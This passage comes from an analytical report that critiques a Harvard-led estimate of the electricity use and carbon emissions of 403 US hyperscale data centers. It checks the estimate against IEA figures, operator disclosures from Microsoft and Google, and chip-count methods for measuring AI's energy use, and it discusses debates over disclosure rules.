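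Average emissions rates can't support that conclusion for new sites. A new data center in Oregon doesn't increase the water available to the state's dams, so its electricity might come from a gas plant, or from hydropower that would otherwise have gone to California, where a gas plant would have to replace it. The difference between the two states' marginal emissions rates could therefore be much smaller than the difference between their average rates.

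### Clean-power contracts

Guidi and colleagues use *location-based* accounting, which bases a site's emissions on its regional grid, whatever power its operator has bought. The large cloud companies are among the biggest private buyers of renewable energy, but they get no direct credit for it under this method. Under *contract-based* accounting, a company that contracts for as much wind power as its data centers use could report emissions near zero, even if the wind farm is in another region and produces most of its electricity at night.

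The team would count a contract only if someone could independently verify that the clean generation matched the site's consumption over time. Öko-Institut also disregards green-power certificates in *Climate Divide Data Centers*, its study of data centers worldwide, because it does not think they guarantee a clean supply.

Location-based accounting is the better choice for comparing grids, but it can undervalue a contract that causes someone to build a new wind farm. The farm lowers the average emissions rate for every customer in its region, so only a small part of the reduction appears in the total of the company that signed the contract. A location-based estimate therefore can't show whether a company's purchases reduced emissions.

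### Hours and on-site power

The study applies one annual emissions rate to each region, although a grid with a lot of solar power is much cleaner at noon than in the evening. Guidi and colleagues say that cooling could shift a site's demand toward cleaner or dirtier hours, depending on the region, and that measuring the effect would require hourly data for both sites and grids. The US Energy Information Administration publishes nearly real-time emissions for each balancing authority, according to Bloomberg Law's *EIA Grid Emissions Tool Aids Big Consumers’ Carbon-Cutting Goals*, but hourly data on the sites' own electricity use are missing. Data centers draw fairly steady power, so the error from using annual averages is probably small compared with a mistake like the one in June.

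Electricity that never passes through the public grid is harder to account for. Guidi and colleagues warn that eGRID may miss generators on customers' premises. They mainly consider rooftop solar, whose omission would make their emission rates too high in some regions. They argue that the national effect is small because small-scale solar supplied only about 2% of US electricity in 2024.

Gas turbines at data centers could instead make the estimate too low, though they are likely to matter more for newer sites than for those in the study. Feldscher (2026), in *Greenhouse emissions expected to surge from gas-powered AI data centers*, reports that the hundreds of huge AI data centers under construction could cause hundreds of millions of tons of emissions in the coming years.

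### Limits on the power lines

Yury Dvorkin, a power systems researcher, told *New Scientist* that the analysis is coarse because it omits network constraints, the limits on how much electricity transmission lines can carry. The study assumes that any plant in a balancing authority can supply any customer there. But when the lines into an area are full, plants inside that area have to meet additional demand, even if cheaper or cleaner electricity is available elsewhere. Naden notes in *Locational Marginal Emission Rates* that such constraints can make marginal emissions higher in one part of a market than in another.

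Trade between regions causes a related problem. eGRID's data describe electricity where plants generate it and, according to EPA's guide, don't account for imports, exports or losses on the way to the customer. Including losses of around 5%, which is typical for the United States, would raise the central estimate to about 27 million tons. EPA considers balancing authorities generally too small for this kind of calculation, and it drew its subregions partly to limit trade across their borders.

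The June preprint doesn't model transmission lines or discuss them among its limitations. The team hasn't addressed this directly, but its general position is that its method allocates existing emissions and doesn't simulate how the grid responds to demand.

Dvorkin's objection is a good one, especially for PJM, whose territory stretches from Illinois to the Atlantic. The study gives Virginia and Ohio the same carbon intensity. EPA's rate is about 268 grams per kWh for the subregion that includes most of Virginia and 413 for the one that includes Ohio. Using those rates instead of a common 325 would lower Virginia's emissions from about 6.8 to 5.6 million tons and raise Ohio's from 2.9 to 3.7 million, but the two states' total would fall by only about 4%. EPA's subregions don't model the power lines either, but the comparison suggests that treating PJM as one pool distorts the state figures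 much more than the national total.

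## How the published result was received and what could be checked

Many reporters who covered the study in November 2026 compared the 403 sites' electricity use with Michigan's. Michigan uses about 100 TWh a year, which matches only the top of the study's range. The study's central estimate of 82 TWh is nearly a fifth lower.

Young (2026) kept the necessary qualifier "nearly" in the title *Study: Hyperscale data centers now use nearly as much power as Michigan*. McRae (2026), in *US data centers are burning through as much electricity as entire states*, called the two amounts "equivalent." A week later, the summary of Udinmwen's *So much for green AI* (2026) said the sites were "burning more power than Michigan," which would be borderline even in the highest scenario. Shah named Wisconsin, Michigan and Indiana in one headline, although Wisconsin uses only around 70 TWh. A photo caption in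 National Geographic's *The Most Powerful Data Centers Use as Much Electricity as an Entire State* (2026) applied the comparison to "all" US hyperscale data centers, although the team had left out 272 of the sites on its list.

The researchers themselves compared the data centers' electricity use with Michigan's. In the June preprint, Guidi and colleagues call the consumption of Indiana, Michigan and Tennessee "comparable" to their total, without specifying a scenario. The comparison fits the February draft's 93.66 TWh better and may date from then. Dominici applied it to the upper estimate in her post, but most headlines left out that detail.

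She was less careful when she spoke to the Associated Press. *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026) quotes her as saying that the sites' CO2 emissions equal those of "an entire state like Michigan or a small European country." Denmark, the country named in the article, is a reasonable match, but Michigan's energy-related emissions are well over 100 million tons a year, and the study's highest figure is 31 million. She may have been thinking of electricity.

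State shares are more useful than any of these comparisons. Aldern (2026) reports in *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* that hyperscale sites account for at least 10% of the electricity sold in each of at least four states. Based on the preprint's state totals, these are probably Virginia, Oregon, Iowa and Nebraska. Nebraska only just qualifies in the central scenario, where its eight sites use about 3.5 TWh of the roughly 35 TWh sold in the state. In the lowest scenario they use about 2.9 TWh, which is below 10%.

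### Public code, private site data

Alex de Vries-Gao, who studies the electricity use of AI and cryptocurrency at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, told *New Scientist* that the results can't really be validated because they depend on commercial data and assumed loads. He also found them consistent with international estimates.

The team's code is public. According to Guidi and colleagues, the repository contains the model used to estimate missing capacities, the emissions calculation and the scripts that draw the figures. But a confidentiality agreement covers the site data, so the team can't release names or coordinates. The team instead provides invented sites, anonymized inputs to the capacity model, and totals by state and balancing authority. Researchers can ask the last author for the real dataset to collaborate with the team, which isn't quite the same as checking the results independently.

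| What is public | What an outsider can test | What an outsider can't test |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Whether the calculation follows the method described | Whether the inputs are right |
| Synthetic sites | Whether the code runs from start to finish | Any real site's capacity |
| Anonymized model inputs | How the capacity model handles floor area, climate and region | Baxtel's capacity figures |
| State and regional totals | The emissions step, and the effect of another load coefficient | Which sites make up each total |

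The synthetic sites preserve marginal distributions, meaning that each variable has the right spread when taken alone. They can have realistic capacities and floor areas without pairing them realistically. That would be enough to reproduce the national electricity total, which depends only on the sum of the capacities, but not to find out how well floor area predicts capacity. Reproducing the total is a weak test, since anyone who knows the average capacity can calculate it.

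The regional totals are more useful. A reader can divide a state's annual consumption by 8,760 hours and by the coefficient of 0.58 to get the combined capacity of its sites, then recalculate the state's consumption with another coefficient, such as 0.50. On the team's public dashboard, the figure for a county with only one site is the estimate for that site, so anyone with a utility filing that gives the site's actual consumption could compare the two. This would test the capacity and load estimates together, which running the code can't do.

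Emissions are the easiest part to check, because anyone can download the EPA's power plant data. A reader could have used those data to catch the likely error in the June figure. No comparable public data exist for Baxtel's capacities or the load coefficient, the two inputs de Vries-Gao objected to. Another team could buy Baxtel's list and repeat the work, but any errors in the listed capacities would carry over.

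### The International Energy Agency benchmark

The "international estimates" matter more, then, since they come from outside the study. In the June preprint, Guidi and colleagues compare their total with *Energy and AI*, a 2025 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics. They take two numbers from it, about 200 TWh for all US data centers in 2024 and a hyperscale share of about 60%:

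200 TWh × 0.60 = 120 TWh

The 403 sites would then account for 56% of US hyperscale electricity use in the lowest scenario, 68% in the central one and 82% in the highest. The team calls this "broadly consistent in scale."

The 200 TWh figure seems slightly too high. *Energy demand from AI*, a chapter of the IEA report, projects that US data centers will use around 240 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, an increase of 130%, which implies about 185 TWh in 2024. The chapter also gives their use as around 540 kWh per person, or 184 TWh for 340 million people. Another extract from the report gives a total of around 180 TWh. The team may have rounded up, or carried the number over from its 2024 preprint, which cited 200 TWh as the IEA's figure for 2022.

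The 60% is harder to trace. The text of the IEA chapter gives no hyperscale share for the United States. It does put servers at around 60% of electricity demand in modern data centers, with cooling, storage and other equipment using the rest. The team may have mistaken this for the hyperscale share or worked out its own figure from other IEA data. The preprint doesn't explain how the team got the 60%.

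Still, 60% is believable, as are 50% and 70%, because hyperscale and colocation sites together used about 90% of US server electricity in 2023. The choice among these figures makes a large difference.

| All US data centers, 2024 | Hyperscale share | Hyperscale total | Sample's share, central (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 TWh | 60% | 120 TWh | 68% (56–82%) |
| 185 TWh | 70% | 130 TWh | 63% (52–76%) |
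| 185 TWh | 60% | 111 TWh | 74% (61–89%) |
| 185 TWh | 50% | 93 TWh | 88% (73–107%) |

At 107%, the 403 sites would have used more electricity than all US hyperscale sites combined. So if the share is 50%, either the highest scenario is too high or the two sources define hyperscale differently.

The sample's share of national capacity is also unknown, so even better inputs wouldn't make this comparison a test of the load coefficient. Suppose all US hyperscale sites used 111 TWh. If the 403 sites have 60% of the capacity, their average coefficient would have to be about 0.47. If they have 80%, it would have to be about 0.63. Nobody knows which share is closer, so the benchmark can't be used to distinguish between most of the team's scenarios.

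The benchmark is itself an estimate. The IEA bases its forecasts chiefly on industry projections of server shipments, and Berkeley Lab uses the same kind of data, so it isn't surprising that the IEA's 185 TWh for 2024 is close to the lab's 192 TWh. De Vries-Gao is right that the Harvard-led estimate is consistent with such figures, but an estimate of 60 TWh or 110 TWh would also have been roughly consistent with them.

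### Scaling from 403 sites to 675

The simplest way to allow for the missing sites is to assume that they resemble the ones in the sample:

82 TWh × 675 ÷ 403 = 137 TWh

The four scenarios give 113 to 165 TWh. The central estimate is above the 120 TWh benchmark and is about three quarters of the IEA's total for all US data centers. The highest estimate would leave only 20 TWh of that total for all other US data centers combined, which is hard to believe.

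One explanation is that the missing sites are smaller than average. Guidi and colleagues seem to assume this when they write that omitting smaller facilities has limited influence on the totals, because large sites use most of the electricity. But the missing sites appear to be the ones for which Baxtel had no capacity figure, so the team can't have known their size. The total is 109 TWh if the missing sites average half the size of the others, and about 165 TWh if they average one and a half times the size, as new AI campuses might.

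Another explanation is that the load coefficient, *u*, is too high. The scaled total would fall to 120 TWh if *u* were 0.51, and to 111 TWh if it were 0.47. Both values are near the bottom of the team's range, and most of the metered evidence also supports values there. This suggests that the coefficient may be too high, but it depends on the missing sites being of average size.

For the same reason, 137 TWh is only a rough guide to the national hyperscale total, not a strict upper or lower limit. Baxtel's list is probably incomplete, but some of the 272 might have failed the team's image check, and some may have opened partway through the year.

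### Other site-level inventories

The study closest in method is *The Regional Climate Divide of Data Centers* (Gröger and Behrens, 2026), which the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, carried out for Greenpeace. It started with a BloombergNEF list of about 6,700 sites worldwide and estimated that US data centers used 247 TWh in 2025. The BloombergNEF list gives the capacity of the computing equipment, so anyone comparing it with Baxtel's list building by building would first have to adjust for PUE.

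Gröger and Behrens scaled their results to the IEA's worldwide total of 485 TWh, so their US figure of 247 TWh isn't an independent check on the IEA. They used the list only to divide that total among countries. This gave the United States 51%, compared with about 45% in the IEA's own figures for 2024. At the IEA's share, the US total would have been about 216 TWh.

Gröger and Behrens describe their absolute figures as lower bounds because they think the list covers only about half of installed capacity. They base this on Germany, where they calculated 11 TWh and a government figure was 22 TWh. But they scaled all their figures to the IEA's total of 485 TWh, so their worldwide figure could be too low by half only if the IEA's is as well. The institute's own earlier top-down estimate for 2025 was 651 TWh, which is about a third higher than the IEA's total and well short of double.

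In their study, Amazon Web Services, Meta, Google and Microsoft together account for 45% of worldwide data center emissions, which gives a rough idea of the hyperscale share. Other companies also run hyperscale sites, and the US share is probably higher than the world's, so a US share of 60% remains possible.

The working paper by Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber gives 230 TWh for the United States alone in 2025. *Mapping the environmental costs of U.S. data centers*, a project page from emLab, a research group at UC Santa Barbara, probably describes the same dataset. It reports an average of seven new data centers a month from 2010 to 2025 and projects 65 a month from 2026 to 2030. Those rates add up to about 5,200 data centers, close to the 5,105 existing and planned campuses in the working paper. If the dataset is the same, the projected 65 a month includes every announced project.

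These inventories agree reasonably well on the national total, but this does little to support the 82 TWh estimate because both cover data centers of every kind in a later year, and each depends on an assumed load or on the IEA's total. Comparing capacities for the same buildings would be more informative, but the researchers can't easily publish that comparison because they all work from proprietary lists.

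### Is 82 TWh a large undercount?

In a note about the study for her newsletter, *Heated*, the climate journalist Emily Atkin called the emissions figure "almost certainly a massive, massive undercount" and blamed Congress and state governments for letting technology companies disclose so little. The newsletter's headline article pointed to the 272 sites the team had left out.

The estimate of 82 TWh is probably not too low for the 403 sites in the year to April 2025, and utility records from Virginia and Texas suggest that it may be too high. But it is probably too low for all US hyperscale sites. Their true total would be 1.4 to 1.5 times as large based on the IEA-based figures of 111 to 120 TWh, or 1.7 times as large based on the scaled figure of 137 TWh. It could hardly be more than about 2.3 times as large, because that would equal all the electricity the IEA attributes to US data centers.

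Atkin's claim of a massive undercount is weaker for the number she used, 31 million tons of CO2, because that number is already based on the highest load. It is still an undercount, but not a massive one, since at the published carbon intensity, 111 to 120 TWh would cause about 35 to 38 million tons, 12% to 22% above her figure.

Guidi and colleagues no longer call their total a lower bound, because an overestimate of the load could outweigh the missing sites. This caution is reasonable. If the true coefficient were 0.40, roughly what Dominion's records suggest, the 403 sites would use 56 TWh. Adding 272 missing sites of average size would bring the total to 94 TWh, above the central estimate of 82 TWh. If the missing sites were half that size, the total would be 75 TWh, and the central estimate would be too high even for the whole country.

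On-site power plants make little difference to the estimate, because the team calculates electricity use from capacity, whether the power comes from the grid or a turbine at the site. But if Baxtel listed only a site's grid connection, the team would miss the electricity the site generated for itself.

On-site gas affects the emissions estimate more, because the study uses grid averages. Gröger and Behrens put US emissions at 414 grams of CO2-equivalent per kWh of computing on average, and at up to 727 grams for data centers with dedicated gas plants. By that ratio, if a tenth of the 403 sites' electricity had come from their own gas plants, the central emissions estimate would rise by about 8%, or 2 million tons. The much larger emissions that Feldscher reports are a forecast for data centers still under construction, so they fall outside the year the study covers.

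Separately, growth since April 2025 has made the estimate out of date, but not wrong. Borenstein and McDermott write that the study period came before the AI boom "really got going." That overstates the change, since by Berkeley Lab's figures AI servers already used more than 40 TWh in 2023, but consumption has certainly risen a lot since the study period. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, worldwide demand from data centers grew by 17% that year, and demand from AI-focused sites grew faster.

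US growth was probably higher than 17%. The IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* puts the rise in US electricity demand at 2% in 2025, with data centers contributing around half of the increase. Total US demand is a little over 4,000 TWh, so data centers added about 40 TWh, or 22% of the IEA's 2024 figure for them. Berkeley Lab's growth rate is also about 22%. *US hyperscale Data Centres to consume 22% more power* (2025) describes a forecast of about the same rate for US hyperscale sites by the research firm 451 Research.

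If hyperscale consumption has kept growing by 17% to 22% a year, the figure equivalent to the study's 82 TWh would be roughly 105 to 112 TWh for the year to November 2026. Much of the increase would come from buildings that weren't among the 403. So the sites may well use as much electricity as Michigan by now, though the study didn't find that they did in the year it measured.

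## What operators disclose and what it means for measuring AI's electricity use

In July 2026, a month after the team's revised preprint came out, Microsoft published its data centers' electricity use by location for the first time, according to Changemakr Asia's *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap*. The figures in Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) cover the year to June 2025. Ten months of that year fall within the study period, so anyone can now compare the Harvard-led estimate with an operator's own numbers for a few states. The figures don't separate AI from other computing.

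### What the four largest operators publish

Microsoft used 37.0 TWh worldwide that year, up 24%, including 20.9 TWh in North America, up 26%. Its location table covers only data centers it owns and runs. The eleven US entries, each for a city or metropolitan area, total 11.7 TWh. The largest is Boydton, in southern Virginia, which used 3.1 TWh, the same as 21 Virginia sites at the study's average.

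| State | Microsoft's own data centers (TWh) | Study's central estimate, all operators (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 4.0 | 21.0 |
| Iowa | 2.2 | 7.0 |
| Texas | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| Wyoming | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Arizona | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Illinois | 0.4 | 2.3 |

The accounting firm Deloitte did a limited review of the company-wide total but did not review the location table. Where Microsoft lacked primary data for a site, it estimated electricity use from the site's capacity and a coefficient, as Guidi and colleagues did for every site.

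Google used 43.6 TWh worldwide in 2025, according to New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year*. Its data centers used 42 TWh of that, up 38.4% in a year, according to S&P Global (2026). Google reported 37% growth in its electricity demand in its own announcement, *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*. In earlier reports, Google gave the PUE and water use of individual campuses but not their electricity use.

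Meta's latest figures, in its *2025 Environmental Data Index* (2025), are a year older, covering 2024. Earlier editions listed electricity use by data center location. The index also shows that a headline emissions figure is a poor measure of electricity use. After subtracting its clean-power contracts, Meta reports only 1,358 tons of CO2-equivalent from the electricity it bought. Its total emissions are 8.2 million tons with the contracts and 15.6 million without them.

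Amazon's reporting is the hardest to use because its company-wide figures combine data centers with warehouses and delivery vans. Quartz (2026) reports a 16% rise in Amazon's emissions, but nobody can convert that figure into electricity use for Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. Computing's *Built at any cost* gives an estimate of about 900 AWS data centers worldwide, since none of the big cloud companies publishes a full list.

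Microsoft's fact sheet has no table for AI, and the closest Google has come is an energy figure for a single chatbot prompt.

### Why company totals don't fit the 403 sites

Leasing is the main obstacle. Microsoft's own data centers accounted for only about 43% of its electricity use, according to S&P Global (2026), and the company is leasing more capacity from other firms. Of the 20.9 TWh Microsoft used in North America, 9.2 TWh is not in the US location table. Most of that is probably in leased buildings, some of which may be among the study's colocation sites. The study counts all the electricity used in such a building, including by any other tenants, while Microsoft's total includes only its own share.

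Oracle is a more extreme case because much of its cloud equipment sits inside data centers run by Amazon, Microsoft and Google. According to Computing, this is why its reported emissions from electricity look so low. Adding up company totals could therefore count the same electricity twice or miss it, depending on how landlord and tenant divide it in their reports.

The number of buildings is also a poor guide to a company's electricity use. *Computing* finds it hard to explain why Google, with around 30 campuses, reported higher emissions from electricity in 2024 than Microsoft, with 400 or more data centers. The companies' electricity totals largely explain the difference. Google has fewer but much larger sites, and its growth rate implies that it used about 31 TWh in 2024, slightly more than the 29.8 TWh Microsoft used in the year to June 2024.

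The reporting years also differ, and people outside the team can't find out which company each of the 403 sites belongs to because of the study's confidentiality agreement.

Dominici writes that the team "deliberately did not rely on" companies' sustainability reports, and that its code is public, so anyone can check the work. Leaving out company figures makes sense because a study that used them could not serve as a check on them. There was also a practical reason to leave them out, since Microsoft had not yet published its location table when the team built its estimate, and a worldwide total would not have helped estimate a single building's electricity use.

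Microsoft's emissions figures show the need for independent estimates more clearly than its electricity figures do. The 20.9 TWh it used in North America counted as 1,232 tons of emissions under contract-based accounting and 6.3 million tons under location-based accounting, the method Guidi and colleagues use. Microsoft's worldwide contract-based figure for emissions from purchased electricity also rose tenfold in a year, partly because the company stopped counting one type of renewable energy certificate, while the location-based figure rose by 21%.

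Although the study did not rely on operators' reports, its results can be compared with them. Microsoft's location-based emissions in North America work out to about 300 grams of CO2-equivalent per kWh. That is close to the 314 grams implied by the published paper and far below the 545 grams in the June preprint, which supports the view that the June figure was a mistake. The comparison is only approximate, because Microsoft's region includes Canada and its sites are in different places from the study's sample as a whole.

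The electricity totals allow a cruder check of the study's coverage. Microsoft's 20.9 TWh is about a quarter of the study's 82 TWh. If Google's data centers used the same share of their electricity in North America as Microsoft's did, they used about 19 TWh there during the study period. The two companies would then total about 40 TWh, before counting Amazon, Meta, Oracle or Apple. This is consistent with the 403 sites being well short of all US hyperscale sites, though Google's regional split is a guess.

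### A comparison in Wyoming

In Wyoming, the study has only two sites, and Microsoft is the major cloud company with data centers in Cheyenne. The preprint's average of 0.61 TWh per site gives 1.22 TWh for the state in the central scenario, which implies a combined capacity of 240 MW. Microsoft reports that its Cheyenne data centers used 1.09 TWh, an average draw of 125 MW:

125 MW ÷ 240 MW = 0.52

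If the two sites are Microsoft's and include everything it owns there, their facility-load coefficient was 0.52, and the central scenario, which uses 0.58, overstates their consumption by about 12%. Utility records from other states also support the lower half of the study's range.

The result depends on guessing who owns the sites, since neither the study nor Baxtel names the owners. If Microsoft has buildings in Cheyenne that the study missed, the coefficient for the two in the sample would be lower than 0.52. If one of the two belongs to another company, the calculation doesn't work. Microsoft's figure still makes the Wyoming capacities more believable. About 120 MW each looked very high for buildings of 18,000 square meters, but the figure shows that Microsoft's Cheyenne sites need more than 125 MW.

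For the other states in the table, Microsoft's share of the study's capacity is unknown, so the same division isn't possible.

The company reports also suggest that hyperscale consumption has grown faster since the study period than the 17% to 22% a year estimated for data centers in general. The study's 82 TWh would grow to about 118 TWh for the year to November 2026 at Microsoft's North American rate of 26% a year, or about 136 TWh at Google's 38%. Companies that are taking over work from other firms' server rooms will grow faster than the sector as a whole, so applying these rates to all data centers would overstate growth.

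### The arguments about secrecy

Operators usually defend secrecy on grounds of competition, security and obligations to customers.

The competitive argument has some merit, because electricity use reveals how much computing a company has. A thousand eight-chip training servers draw about 8.8 MW with cooling, so a rival who saw a campus's load rise by 100 MW could infer that the operator had switched on roughly 90,000 AI chips, and might guess when its next model was due. Microsoft publishes only an annual total for a metropolitan area, which would reveal much less than monthly or hourly figures.

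The security concern is that a public list of sites and their power supplies would help someone planning an attack. This seems a better argument for withholding electrical layouts than for withholding annual consumption figures. A large data center is hard to hide, and its address often appears in planning documents.

Customer confidentiality matters most to colocation firms. When one tenant fills a building, publishing the building's electricity use also reveals the tenant's, and the firm's contract with the tenant may forbid that.

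According to Computing, a leaked Amazon memo reported in 2025 indicated that the company would rather be criticized for secrecy than be transparent, which it thought would do it more harm. The memo was about water, but the same reasoning could apply to electricity.

Those who want disclosure tend to argue that people need the information to make decisions. According to Edwards, Guidi told *Newsweek* that companies and officials are deciding where to build data centers and how to power them "right now," with very little information about individual sites. Atkin argues that the public deserves to know how many of these sites exist and how much they pollute, so that it can decide whether what AI offers is worth the damage. Computing, which writes for corporate technology buyers, says that if a cloud company won't disclose how much water its data centers use or how much of its renewable power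 is running, customers should treat that as evidence of how seriously it takes accountability.

Guidi and colleagues contrast data centers with "other sectors with more transparent reporting standards." Power generation is one such sector. Power companies also compete with one another, yet the team could look up their plants' annual output and emissions for free. The team had to pay for even a list of data centers, which are the plants' largest new customers.

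The case for disclosure is strongest for annual electricity use by site. Researchers and local officials would get most of what they need for estimates like this one, and competitors would learn much less than they would from hourly load. Microsoft has already published something close to this for its own locations, which makes it harder for other operators to argue that publishing it is impossible.

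### What the rules require

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring disclosure. Under rules it adopted in 2024, operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power must report each site's IT power, floor area and annual energy use to a European database, along with other measures, but not its hourly load. The reported figures would cover both unknowns in the Harvard team's formula, but those for individual sites are confidential, and the public can see only totals and averages for countries and for the EU as a whole. A researcher could use these to estimate how close to capacity a country's data centers run on average, but not to check an estimate for a single building.

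In voluntary pilot surveys, the US Energy Information Administration asks about the energy use of individual sites, but the surveys cover only a sample, so they wouldn't produce a national list even if every respondent answered in full. The agency could publish the results as totals or by site. It already publishes the output of individual power plants, so publishing by site would not be new to it.

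The Clean Cloud Act, a Senate bill from April 2025, would go further by requiring federal agencies to collect annual electricity data from data centers with more than 100 kW of installed IT power. That threshold would cover every site in the study and thousands of smaller ones. The bill's main purpose is to limit emissions from data centers' electricity use, which gives the industry reasons to oppose it that are unrelated to confidentiality.

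State measures have mostly dealt with problems other than public reporting of electricity use. A 2025 Texas law requires customers seeking a grid connection of 75 MW or more to tell their utility about backup generators and any similar requests elsewhere in the state. This helps grid planners spot duplicate projects, but it doesn't tell the public how much electricity a site uses each year. In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required data centers to report their water use, saying he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements before understanding their effect on businesses and consumers.

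Duke's Nicholas Institute (2025) suggests that policymakers could require estimates of a data center's energy and water use before they approve construction. These estimates would help a town decide on a permit. Like utility contracts, though, they could overstate consumption, because companies tend to plan for more power than they end up using. The estimates would be much more useful if operators also had to report their actual use a few years later.

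Dominici's team has started collecting permits and satellite images for a larger dataset of existing and planned sites. She told Harvard Magazine that data centers with private generators are often much harder to track than those that draw on the grid. A gas turbine's permit limits how much it may generate or emit, but the actual amounts can be far lower.

### Why 82 TWh isn't AI's electricity use

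The 82 TWh covers both AI and ordinary cloud computing, such as storage and search, and operators don't disclose the mix. A good deal of AI also runs outside the 403 sites, in the hyperscale sites the team couldn't measure and in other colocation buildings. Dividing an estimate of AI's electricity use by 82 TWh can therefore be misleading, because the estimate may include servers outside the sample and the 82 TWh includes work that isn't AI.

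### Counting chips

AI's electricity use can also be estimated without data on individual buildings, by multiplying the number of AI chips by the power they draw. Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers*, did this for the United States. They started with forecasts of how many AI chips manufacturers can make, because production is the bottleneck, then used server specifications and assumptions about adoption to estimate the total power of AI servers installed each year. They divided those servers among the states based on where large AI companies already have data centers, and added energy for cooling and losses, which make up about 11% of the total in their model.

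Their five scenarios have AI servers using 147 to 245 TWh a year between 2024 and 2030, with 174 TWh in the middle case. These seem to be averages over the seven years, so the early years would be well below them and 2030 well above. Dividing them by the study's 82 TWh gives an impossible AI share of 180% to 300%. The share exceeds 100% because most of the servers in the projection didn't exist in April 2025, and many will be in buildings that weren't in the sample.

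The emissions figures are closer together than the electricity figures, but they don't show that AI causes nearly all hyperscale emissions. Xiao and colleagues project 24 to 44 million tons of CO2-equivalent a year, and the published hyperscale estimate is 21 to 31 million tons of CO2. The ranges overlap because Xiao and colleagues project about twice as much electricity use, at roughly half the carbon intensity (150 to 180 grams per kWh, compared with 314). They assume that the grid gets cleaner through 2030, with help from the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 climate law that Congress has since cut back.

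Guidi and colleagues rightly say that the two studies aren't directly comparable. They call the AI projection a "lower-scope" benchmark, and it does cover less, but its electricity total is larger. They also leave out the word "annual" in their introduction, so the 24 to 44 million tons reads like a total for the whole period. The Next Web's *How many cars’ worth of CO2 will US data centres really emit?* traces a worse error, a widely shared headline about 24 million cars, to someone apparently mistaking tons for cars. The projection's own comparison was to 5 to 10 million cars.

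De Vries-Gao, who questioned whether anyone could validate the Harvard-led results, used a similar method for the whole world in a 2025 commentary in the journal *Joule*. He estimated how many AI chips the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could have packaged in 2023 and 2024, and concluded that the finished systems might draw 5.3 to 9.4 gigawatts, or 46 to 82 TWh a year. The top of his range matches the Harvard-led study's central figure only by coincidence, because his estimate covers AI hardware in every country and excludes ordinary servers.

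Chip counts are probably the best available way to estimate AI's total electricity use, because few companies make the chips and tracking their output is easier than tracking thousands of buildings. But the counts don't show where the chips are, and estimating electricity use from them still requires an assumption about how hard the chips run.

### Energy per prompt

Company figures for a single query come from operators' own measurements but cover a tiny part of what AI does. Google put the median text prompt in its Gemini app at 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, about what a 100-watt television uses in nine seconds. A billion such prompts a day would use about 0.09 TWh a year, or 0.2% of the electricity that Google's data centers used in 2025.

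That doesn't mean AI is 0.2% of Google's electricity use, because the figure excludes training, images, video and the AI features in search. It is also a median, so multiplying it by the number of prompts doesn't give the total. Suppose 99 prompts in a hundred use 0.24 watt-hours each and the other one, a long research task, uses 100 watt-hours. The median is still 0.24, but the average is about 1.24, five times as high. Google cautions that the energy per prompt will change as models and users' behavior change, and that nobody has independently verified its estimates. The figure is useful for judging the effect of one short question, but nearly useless for estimating a national total.

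### Tracking AI campuses

Epoch AI's database of AI data centers comes closest to the Harvard team's approach, since it also works site by site. Most of the work at these sites is AI, so there is less need to guess what share is AI.

But the database measures power capacity, so converting it to annual consumption requires a PUE and a load coefficient. It also leaves out AI that runs in ordinary cloud buildings, and its biggest entries are too recent for the study. Microsoft was still building its Fairwater site in Wisconsin, for example, when the study period ended. At a PUE of 1.2 and a load coefficient of 0.58, the completed site would use nearly 14 TWh a year, a sixth of the study's total for 403 sites.

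| Estimate | Area and period | Result | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard-led study | US, May 2024–April 2025 | 68–99 TWh | All computing at 403 hyperscale sites |
| Xiao and colleagues | US, 2024–2030 | 147–245 TWh a year | AI servers in any building, projected |
| De Vries-Gao | World, chips made in 2023–2024 | 46–82 TWh a year | AI hardware |
| Google | One app, May 2025 | 0.24 Wh | A median text prompt |
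| Epoch AI | One Wisconsin campus, when complete | 2,263 MW | Power for computers, before cooling |

The closest match in place and time is Berkeley Lab's figure of just over 40 TWh for US GPU servers in 2023. The lab assigned half of that to hyperscale sites. Adding 20% for cooling and losses gives 24 TWh, or 29% of the study's central estimate. The true share for the study period could be higher, because operators installed many more AI servers in 2024, or lower, because some of those servers were at hyperscale sites outside the sample. The even split between hyperscale and colocation sites is an assumption, and no operator has published the figures that would replace it.
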